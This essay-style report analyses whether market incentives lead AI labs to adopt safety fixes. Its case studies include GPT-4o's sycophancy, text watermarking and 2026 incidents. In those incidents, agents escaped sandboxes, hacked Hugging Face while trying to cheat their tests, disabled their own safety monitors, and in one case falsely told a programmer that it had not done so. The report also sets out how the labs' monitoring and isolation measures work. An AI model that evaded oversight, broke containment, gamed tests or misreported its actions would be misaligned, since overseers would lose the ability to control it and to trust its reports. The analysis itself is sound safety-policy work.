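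Suppose a failure does $100 million of harm a year and a fix costs the lab $20 million a year. If customers bear $80 million of the harm and can trace half of that to the model, they would pay up to $40 million to eliminate it, so the lab can profit from the fix. If customers bear only $30 million and can trace half, the lab can recover at most $15 million. It would lose at least $5 million by adopting the fix, even though society would be $80 million better off.

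The same questions give rough answers for real failures. The last column here is a judgement:

| Failure | Who bears most of the harm | When it shows | Commercial reason to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes programs that crash | The customer | At once | Strong |
| A chatbot invents a court case | The lawyer who cites it, and the client | When somebody checks | Fairly strong |
| A chatbot praises a bad plan | The user and the user's family | Weeks later, if ever | Weak, since the user may have enjoyed the praise |
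| A student hands in a chatbot's essay | Teachers and other students | Often never | Negative, since some customers want to hide their use of AI |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | The public | Perhaps only after an attack | Mostly fear of regulation and scandal |

A lab's interests can also differ from those of the employee who decides whether to adopt a fix. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's user numbers may turn down a fix that would pay for itself in two years. Outsiders rarely know how a lab sets bonuses, but labs sometimes describe the tests that a model must pass before release. Those tests are a good guide to which failures can delay a manager's launch.

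### The case that commercial incentives are enough

Customers want much of what safety researchers want. A shop that lets an AI agent issue refunds needs the agent to follow the shop's instructions and ignore any that a stranger has hidden in an email. A lab with a more reliable agent should win that shop's business.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023) applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. He argued that the main limit on a lab's ability to sell AGI could be its ability to align it, or make it reliably behave as intended. In his view, no company would be able to deploy a system that experts widely believed had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. He expected alarming demonstrations to bring pressure from journalists, governments, employees and company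 boards, much as the United States went from inattention to lockdown within weeks early in the covid pandemic. He added that a clumsy and overcautious response would make a convincing safety solution even more valuable.

Aschenbrenner thought less dramatic failures would have the same effect. Companies could hardly use a model throughout the economy if nobody could ensure it obeyed the law. The methods of the time relied on people checking what a model did, and people cannot check 100,000 lines of code they do not understand. He wrote that if this became a barrier to deployment in even half of possible futures, a solution would be enormously valuable to the lab that had it.

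He also suggested in a footnote that labs might keep valuable alignment methods secret. That would weaken the adoption inference, because labs could already be using the most valuable fixes without outsiders being able to tell.

The argument's main weakness is that it relies on buyers and officials to judge whether a solution works. Suppose one training method halves how often a model deceives people, both in tests and in ordinary use, and another halves it only in tests but costs a tenth as much. A customer who sees only the test results has no reason to pay extra for the first. Aschenbrenner asked for a solution clear enough to produce a consensus, but a lab can make money from one that only looks convincing.

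His argument also relies heavily on politics. Customers may never notice a model's contribution to a distant disaster, so pressure to adopt a fix would have to come from governments, which companies lobby. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) lists market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risks. Competition rewards a developer for releasing models quickly, while people outside the company bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.

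### One provider and several competing firms

Many people use frontier models through products that other companies build on them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models who would pay for safety in such a market. In one example, competing travel agencies all use the same chatbot. If it gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, that customer's agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty.

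The decisions come in this order:

1. The provider of the model chooses how much safety data to train it on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Everyone wants to maximise profit and looks ahead to the later steps. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

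cost = a + b / D^β, with D = k + n^ρ.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is how much accidents add when there is little safety data. D is the effective amount of that data, combining the firm's own examples, k, with the provider's, n. The exponent β sets how fast accidents fall as data grows, so if β is 1, doubling D halves the cost of accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's examples fit a travel agency's customers less well than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples count as much as 100 of the agency's, but they help every agency at once.

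Each firm works out a target for D and collects whatever the provider's data doesn't cover. If the target is 500, the firm collects 400 examples when the provider's data is worth 100 examples, and 300 when it is worth 200.

Tsoy finds that competing firms aim for more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, whose losses it ignores. Tsoy's formulas imply, for example, that five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1 aim for about 53 per cent more safety data than would be best for their combined profits. That is still about 3 per cent less than would be best for the industry and its customers together, because customers gain when firms' costs fall.

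The provider, by contrast, invests too little to maximise the industry's profit, because it recovers through fees only part of what its safety data saves the firms. With fixed subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it keeps half of those savings, and if ρ is 0.5, it collects a quarter of the profit-maximising amount of data. It invests even less if it charges per token. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but they don't do so when each negotiates separately.

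In this example, the firms cover the shortfall with their own data, so accidents are no more common. This is wasteful because five firms each pay for work that the provider could have done once. Someone who checks only what the lab does could also miss a fix that its business customers have already added.

These results come from theory alone, and some of the assumptions are generous. The theory assumes that more safety data never makes an AI model less useful, even though some users like certain failures, such as flattery. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Most importantly, the theory covers everyday accidents that become rarer as data accumulates and excludes catastrophic risk.

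### What a catastrophe would be worth preventing

A catastrophe would hurt people who had never bought an AI product, so the fees labs charge could not reflect what those people would have paid to avoid it. In 2025 the economist Charles Jones estimated how much a society should spend to reduce the risk. American officials typically value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. Even after Jones allowed for the chance that the money would achieve little, and gave no weight to future generations, most of his scenarios justified spending at least 1 per cent of national income every year.

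For the United States, 1 per cent would be about $300 billion. Nobody publishes a full account of actual spending. If each of the 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's 2025 estimate cost $1 million a year, including computing, worldwide spending would be $600 million, or one five-hundredth of the $300 billion.

Errors in the headcount could not close such a gap. The estimate is much more sensitive to the probability of catastrophe and to how far extra money would reduce it, and Jones had to assume values for both. A reader who thinks the risk is one in a million would not accept his conclusion, but anyone who thinks it is near 1 per cent should not expect the profit motive to make a lab spend the right amount on reducing it, since the lab's owners would bear only a tiny share of the loss.

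### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on April 25, 2025. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million.

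The cause lay in post-training, when the model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting flattery.

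Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI launched the update anyway. By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, the company could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

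Sycophancy was a well-known failure by then. Researchers at Anthropic published tests for it in 2022, and the next year they reported that people rating chatbot answers sometimes preferred flattering answers to correct ones. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI had the money and expertise to run a sycophancy test before each release. Researchers had already written such tests, and they need little computing power, so cost can't explain why the company didn't run one. Doubt about whether the tests would work is a more plausible reason, since a test of whether a model abandons correct answers might have missed a model that praised a user's anger. But OpenAI did not give this as a reason, and it began adding such tests to its release process after the rollback.

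The company's own explanation is essentially that it overlooked the problem, and the details support that. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of release testing. However, incentives help explain what it overlooked. The tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users, while the trial measured whether ordinary users liked the model, so a harm that users enjoyed could pass both. When testers had doubts but users approved, the company went with the users. Its account also deserves some caution because an oversight is easier for a company to admit than a preference for popularity.

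The quick withdrawal is good evidence for the commercial argument, since the flattery was obvious and embarrassing. A milder version might have raised approval without causing a scandal, and nobody would have had a reason to withdraw it.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, and it published sycophancy results in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so many people missed the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Reducing flattery can therefore hurt a lab's business even when testing for it costs almost nothing.

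### Tools that OpenAI had already helped to build

In October 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, published an analysis of a very long conversation in which ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian who ran a small business, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

Adler ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly earlier that year. According to Futurism, the classifiers marked more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent as affirming that he was unique. OpenAI had not said whether it used them on its own products.

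Someone at OpenAI had noticed the problem, since its researchers helped build a way to measure it. But the finding doesn't show that the company ignored a working fix. Adler chose a conversation he knew had gone badly, so his result doesn't show how often the classifiers raise false alarms, which OpenAI is in the best position to measure. If the classifiers also marked 60 per cent of messages in harmless conversations, an alarm based on them would go off constantly. A lab would also need a response to the alarm, such as ending the conversation or switching to another model, and evidence that the response helped the user.

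The possible harm is large because so many people use the product. The Pulitzer Center reports OpenAI's estimate, also from October 2025, that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.07 per cent, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure cannot show how many were already ill or whether ChatGPT made anybody worse, and OpenAI warned that it might change significantly. A month later, seven families sued the company in the United States. Lawsuits can make a lab pay for harm it could otherwise ignore, but only if the families can trace the harm to the chatbot.

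### A text watermark that waited for a law

OpenAI's text watermark is a better test of whether harm to a lab's own interests can keep it from adopting a fix, because the company had built the watermark and argued about it for years. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that a program can detect but readers can't see. It would help teachers, editors and others find out whether a machine wrote something.

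Anthropic now uses a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method for watermarking text, and describes it in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, and a random number decides which one it uses. The watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it.

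In a simplified version, the key marks half of the possible words at each point, and a watermarked model picks a marked word 60 per cent of the time. Human writers pick one about half the time. In 50 choices, the model will use about 30 marked words, and about one human text in ten would have at least that many by chance. In 400 choices, it will use about 240, which fewer than one human text in 10,000 would match by chance. Long passages are therefore much easier to identify than short ones. A sum or a line of code leaves few choices of wording, so it can contain little of the pattern.

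In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had built a tool to detect text written by ChatGPT. The company had debated the project for about two years and had had the tool ready for about one, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024). A source told the Journal that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*).

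The Journal also described two surveys from April 2023. In the first, as Willison (2024) quotes it, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. The second surveyed ChatGPT users, mostly a different group from the tool's supporters, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use the service less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not.

In *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting. The watermark survived light paraphrasing, but a user could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. The company also worried that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them across a large volume of text. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human writing would flag 10,000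 of a million essays that students wrote themselves.

Google had to consider the same weaknesses, but it still used SynthID to watermark text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024. When it gave some Gemini users watermarked answers, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from ratings of unwatermarked answers. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't spoil the writing, but it doesn't address OpenAI's worry, because the users were rating how the answers read. OpenAI had surveyed people about how they would react to others being able to detect their use of AI.

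Google may also have had more to gain, since it offers SynthID to other companies. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026), but it still held back from watermarking text.

### What changed in 2026

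Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market have until December 2. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply. A California law that took effect in August covers images, video and audio but not text.

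Anthropic is watermarking text from all new Claude models worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe. It reports no practical loss of quality, no extra charge and a negligible effect on speed. Customers cannot turn the watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*. The announcement first appeared as an update to a help page, which the firm takes as a sign that Anthropic was complying with a rule rather than selling a new feature.

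On October 5, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that over the following weeks it would start watermarking text from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, but only in the EU. Developers elsewhere who buy access to its models can turn on the watermark for some models, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector for now.

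Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* gives the results of OpenAI's tests. With the detector set to flag about 1 per cent of unmarked text by mistake, it found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology. It did much worse on mathematics. A separate test measured the effect of replacing words with synonyms in 400-token passages:

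| Share of words replaced | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|
| None | About 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

Small edits damage the watermark so much because each word choice depends on the words before it. If the calculation uses the previous four words, a choice remains readable only when that word and the four before it are unchanged. Replacing 10 per cent of the words at random leaves 59 per cent (0.9⁵) of the choices readable, and replacing 25 per cent leaves 24 per cent (0.75⁵). OpenAI's method may use a different number of words, but any watermark of this type has the same problem.

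A free program for removing watermarks soon became available. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that it collected thousands of endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a day. This suggests that some users mind their AI use being detectable, as OpenAI's survey had found.

OpenAI's staff had argued about the watermark for two years, so the company had not delayed because it overlooked the idea. Doubts about the watermark's effectiveness were reasonable, and the 2026 tests support them for users willing to edit the text. They are less convincing as a full explanation, because a watermark that catches only unedited text would still have caught careless cheating. OpenAI's fear of losing users could also help explain the delay, though people often say in surveys that they will leave a service and then stay.

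A company would limit the new watermark to places where the law required it, such as Europe, whether it feared losing customers or thought the watermark did little good, so the limit doesn't show which reason mattered more. Google's decision is more informative because Google had similar technical information but different business interests, and it adopted a similar tool two years earlier. This suggests that the cost to its own business was a substantial part of OpenAI's reason, though it doesn't show that OpenAI invented its technical doubts.

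The European rule gives OpenAI less to lose by watermarking because it applies to OpenAI's competitors as well. The users in the 2023 survey were imagining a rival that did not watermark its text. In Europe, a ChatGPT user who objects to the watermark will also find one in text from Gemini and new Claude models.

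## What labs and outsiders can observe about safety

Most safety measures are much harder to check from outside than a watermark, which anyone with the right detector can look for in a passage. A customer who uses two chatbots for a month cannot tell which company tested its model more thoroughly, or which would notice sooner if a model misbehaved during a test. A lab that spends money on better testing and monitoring may therefore earn nothing from it, even if its customers would pay for more safety.

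The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as the example. Buyers can't tell sound cars from bad ones, so they offer what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars left on sale are worse on average, so buyers offer even less, and more owners drop out.

The same thing can happen with AI services. Suppose customers would pay $100 a month for a safe service, which costs $85 to provide, and $60 for an unsafe one, which costs $50. If half the companies sell the safe service and customers can't tell which, they will pay the average, $80. A safe company then loses $5 a month on each customer, while an unsafe one makes $30. Once the safe companies have left the market or dropped their precautions, customers expect an unsafe service and pay $60. Nobody sells the safe service, even though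 customers value the extra safety at $40 and it costs $35 to provide.

The quality of Akerlof's cars is fixed before they go on sale, but a lab chooses how careful to be. Companies can therefore abandon safety even in a market where all of them start out safe. If ten companies sell the safe service for $100, each makes $15 per customer. If one then secretly drops its precautions, and customers learn that one company in ten is unsafe but not which one, they will pay $96. The careless company then makes $46 per customer, and the other nine make $11.

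Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A lab that hopes to sell its models for many years has a reputation to protect, but this restrains it only if its carelessness eventually becomes visible. Customers soon notice when a model writes programs that crash, so Akerlof's argument about hidden quality has little force there. It applies much more strongly to precautions against rare events and to anything that happens inside a lab before a model goes on sale.

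### What customers, regulators and a lab's own leaders can see

Customers see a model's answers and whatever test results the lab publishes. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that this leaves the public with no independent way to tell a lab with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre ones. They want the government to license independent organisations to check the labs, and Freedman runs a group that supports a bill that would do this.

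Regulators see more only if a law makes labs disclose more. Laws passed in California and New York rely on safety frameworks that the labs write themselves. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that these laws also leave the labs to verify their own compliance. Politicians can question labs but may not get answers. In August 2026 the American congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year its models had acted outside the environments meant to contain them. Casar (2026) wrote back in September that the company had not addressed the question in its reply or released the records he wanted.

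A lab's leaders can see far more than either group, but only if somebody records an event and passes it on. According to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident, an internal team noticed in late May that AI agents were communicating and accessing the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant this was. This differs from Akerlof's used-car market, where the seller knows the car is bad, because what some of the lab's staff knew had not reached the people who could have acted on it.

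A lab that has adopted a fix may not use it everywhere. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons are well documented, and the company first released models with them in May 2025. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, until April 2026, in which the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's own risk report that August. Before then, an outsider who had read every paper on the classifiers could have correctly concluded that Anthropic had adopted them, but would have had no way to discover the gap.

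### AI agents that left their tests

Several incidents in 2026 provide a rough test of the inference that if labs haven't adopted a precaution, it probably isn't worth adopting. If labs lacked ordinary precautions until something went wrong, then quickly added them, the earlier lack of adoption was poor evidence that the precautions were ineffective or too expensive.

The largest incident happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated from other systems, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Between July 11 and 13, agents got out of the sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The testing organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research examined the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt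 (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them so that they could cheat on it.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during tests. The contractor that built the tests had left an internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. The British government's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the model was supposed to have internet access.

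Both companies have since published accounts of what they had been doing and what they changed. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Precaution | Before the incidents | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence, the settings of the test environment. OpenAI blocked direct internet access but left indirect routes. | Anthropic moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. OpenAI required virtual machines and two independent layers of network controls for high-risk work. |
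| Checks before a test | A contractor's supposedly offline tests had internet access. | Anthropic asked its partners to verify the isolation before every test. |
| Monitoring | OpenAI concentrated on its internal coding agents. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but mostly reviewed samples afterwards. | OpenAI extended monitoring to training and tests of its frontier models. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. |
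| Response to alerts | OpenAI's on-call staff decided on June 27 that a suspicious test could continue. | OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. |
| Instructions | In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions did not list which systems the model could attack. | Anthropic's guidance requires every test to state its limits. |

These are mostly standard security practices. OpenAI's products already had some of the safeguards that its research environment lacked. One is auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI ran it on records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI gave its models the standing instructions and software from its coding product, Codex, and their tendency to attack systems outside the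 test fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level.

OpenAI had a reason for leaving some safeguards out. A test of a model's abilities will underestimate them if a filter blocks the attempt. That explains the missing filters but not the limited monitoring, since an alarm that only alerts staff doesn't change what the model can do.

### How quickly the labs acted and what it cost

OpenAI received the decisive alert on July 19. The next day it stopped the cyber tests involved, cut off most of the research environment's outside connections and required stronger sandboxes. By late August it had extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But it made that assessment knowing what had happened, and a monitor usually appears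 effective when tested on the event that prompted it.

Anthropic built and installed its live classifier within about a month, paused external cyber tests, and briefly paused internal ones. Both kinds of tests had resumed by August 31.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what its new precautions cost, but the interruptions to training give some idea of how much the incidents delayed their work. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted most of the affected training, but some high-risk tasks still awaited human review.

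Anthropic's largest known commitment of staff came before the incidents. In early April, it began a company-wide security programme and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers moved from training models to safeguards. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on the work, their time alone cost about $19 million. Anthropic did not announce the transfer until August 31, so an outsider judging the company's security effort in May would not have known about it.

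Despite all that work, Anthropic wrote that it had "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A purely financial explanation does not easily explain this, because the company was willing to spend a lot on security before anyone outside could see a problem, yet left out a check that would have cost very little. Anthropic also believes the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

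### Audits that gave no warning

Anthropic audits a model's behaviour before releasing it. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said it had not expected misalignment this severe from these audits. It had seen milder versions of the same faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. But it had never run a cyber exercise that both gave mixed signs of being real or simulated and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

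It has since added tests of this kind. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Those figures are hard to interpret because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, and they might behave better in a real one.

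Anthropic's new tests, like OpenAI's tests for flattery, came only after a public failure. But a lab could write thousands of similar tests for failures that have never happened. Picking these tests out of the thousands in March would have been much harder than saying in September that Anthropic should have written them.

### Neglect or hindsight

On one reading, cheap precautions were available all along, and labs didn't take them because nobody rewarded labs for doing so. This could happen without anyone being reckless. Suppose, as an invented example, that live monitoring costs $5 million a year and would prevent half of all serious incidents, each of which would cost the lab $200 million in lost training time and reputation. Monitoring then pays for itself if the yearly chance of an incident is above 5 per cent. A lab that has never seen an incident might put the chance at 1 per cent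 and go without monitoring. After July 2026, no frontier lab could reasonably assume 1 per cent, so monitoring had become a good investment at the same price.

OpenAI's record of warnings partly fits this reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several of them. By June, OpenAI had evidence that the chance of an incident was well above 1 per cent, but the evidence hadn't reached the right people. A higher reward for safety might not have fixed this failure to pass on information.

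The labs had also spent time and resources on some precautions that no customer could see, so customers' ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on an unreleased model after noticing that the model had learned to cheat. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents.

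Alternatively, the precautions may look easy only in hindsight. OpenAI found a serious compromise of an internal system on July 5, fixed the weakness and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown weakness. Labs also have to find a few dangerous events among an enormous number of harmless ones. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but the four incidents involved only seven test runs. An AI model did the reviewing, but somebody still has to decide what it should look for. Human reviewers at Anthropic had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

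Later events support this second reading. On September 20, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed restrictions on internet access that the company had spent two months strengthening. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with access to tools.

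Two of OpenAI's internal coding agents interfered with the systems that monitor them. On October 3, one turned off safety alerts, and on October 6 another removed its monitor and told the programmer that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." OpenAI has not established whether the agents were trying to avoid oversight or were following their instructions too zealously. It had already seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

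According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), OpenAI detected both cases of AI agents disabling monitoring on the day they happened. Neither alert reached the highest severity level, so the work did not stop automatically. OpenAI has since extended auto-review to stop agents from disabling monitoring, and it is developing a system to end any job that lacks the required monitoring.

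In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had already objected to OpenAI's account of the July incident. He praised some of the practical measures but argued that the company was wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic. Stronger sandboxes do not explain why so many agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their task.

Each reading fits some of the precautions. Checking that an offline test is offline takes little effort, and Anthropic's four incidents are good evidence that somebody should have done it. OpenAI also appears to have neglected to make sure that alerts reached the right person. It shut down the tests on July 20, 55 days after the first report of unauthorised internet access in late May, but it caught the October cases on the same day. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the new measures,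 because OpenAI was already monitoring coding agents before July.

Keeping a very capable agent inside a sandbox and training it not to try to leave are harder problems. OpenAI worked on both under intense public pressure and had another failure within two months. The lack of a complete solution before July is therefore not a sign that labs neglected these problems.

### How long the public waited

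Disclosure is the simplest way to let outsiders check a lab's safety. In 2026 the delays varied widely.

| Event | When it happened | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reaches outside systems | January | September |
| First of Anthropic's other three incidents | April | July 30 |
| OpenAI's agents get unauthorised internet access | By May 26 | August |
| An AI agent accesses an Australian government portal | June | September |
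| OpenAI's agents exchange messages on a German wiki | By June | September, from outside researchers |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's coding agents disable monitoring | October 3 and 6 | October 20 |

A lab may disclose an incident late because it was slow to notice it or slow to talk about it. Anthropic began its search on July 23 and published the results a week later, so almost all of the three-month delay over the April incident came before the company noticed it. Casar thought nothing in the company's reply suggested that its own systems would ever have caught it. At OpenAI, a team saw unauthorised internet access in May, but the public did not hear about it until August. The Australian case took about three months to become public, long enough for a government to keep relying on a system without knowing it needed checking.

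OpenAI may have known about its agents' activity on the German wiki and kept quiet. Outside researchers found that the agents had been using the site to communicate, and that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers inferred from the visitor records that employees had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI had apparently not disclosed the episode.

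Freedman and Hadfield wrote in early August that the public knew about the hacking only because the companies chose to reveal it. This was true of Anthropic's incidents but not entirely true of OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had discovered and announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Outsiders can notice when an agent reaches their systems, but they can't see the missing alarms or ignored warnings inside a lab that someone proposing a fix would most like to know about.

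Incident reports also help other labs. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, which uncovered incidents up to three months old. Anthropic built some of its new tests using details OpenAI had published, and strengthened its sandboxes partly because of what OpenAI had reported. A lab that publishes a report bears the embarrassment while its competitors get much of the benefit, so labs will tend to publish too little.

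But quick reports can be wrong. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to have believed it was in a simulation. After more experiments, Anthropic said it should not have based such strong claims on the model's own statements. It now considers the Mythos 5 incident a serious case of misalignment. The first scan had also missed the January incident.

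Disclosure works better when a lab commits to a numerical limit in advance. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Gallagher could point out the conflict because xAI had published both the limit and the score. xAI didn't withdraw the model despite the publicity, though a later one scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a score like that reflects greater honesty or training aimed at the test.

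### What independent evaluators could and could not check

Independent evaluators can see material that a lab won't publish. To investigate the Hugging Face incident, three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. Their report includes agents' reasoning, almost none of which appears in OpenAI's account. When they told OpenAI that the data it had given them was incomplete, the company invited them back and gave them more. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

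OpenAI still set the terms of the review. It chose which dates the review covered, could remove confidential information, and excluded the later attack on its own systems. It also excluded its plans for preventing another incident, so the review cannot show whether the new precautions work. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

They were also unusually frank about the pressure on them, explaining in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an evaluator who needs the lab's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, even if the lab isn't paying them.

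METR's later work with Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's account of its own risks. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, so they could judge its reasoning much better than its facts.

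The next review had far better access, but its public version was less complete. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions but explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

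That is a reasonable ground for hiding how to build models quickly, but a much weaker one for hiding which alarms a lab has installed, who receives them and how those people respond. A rival that learned those things would mostly become safer.

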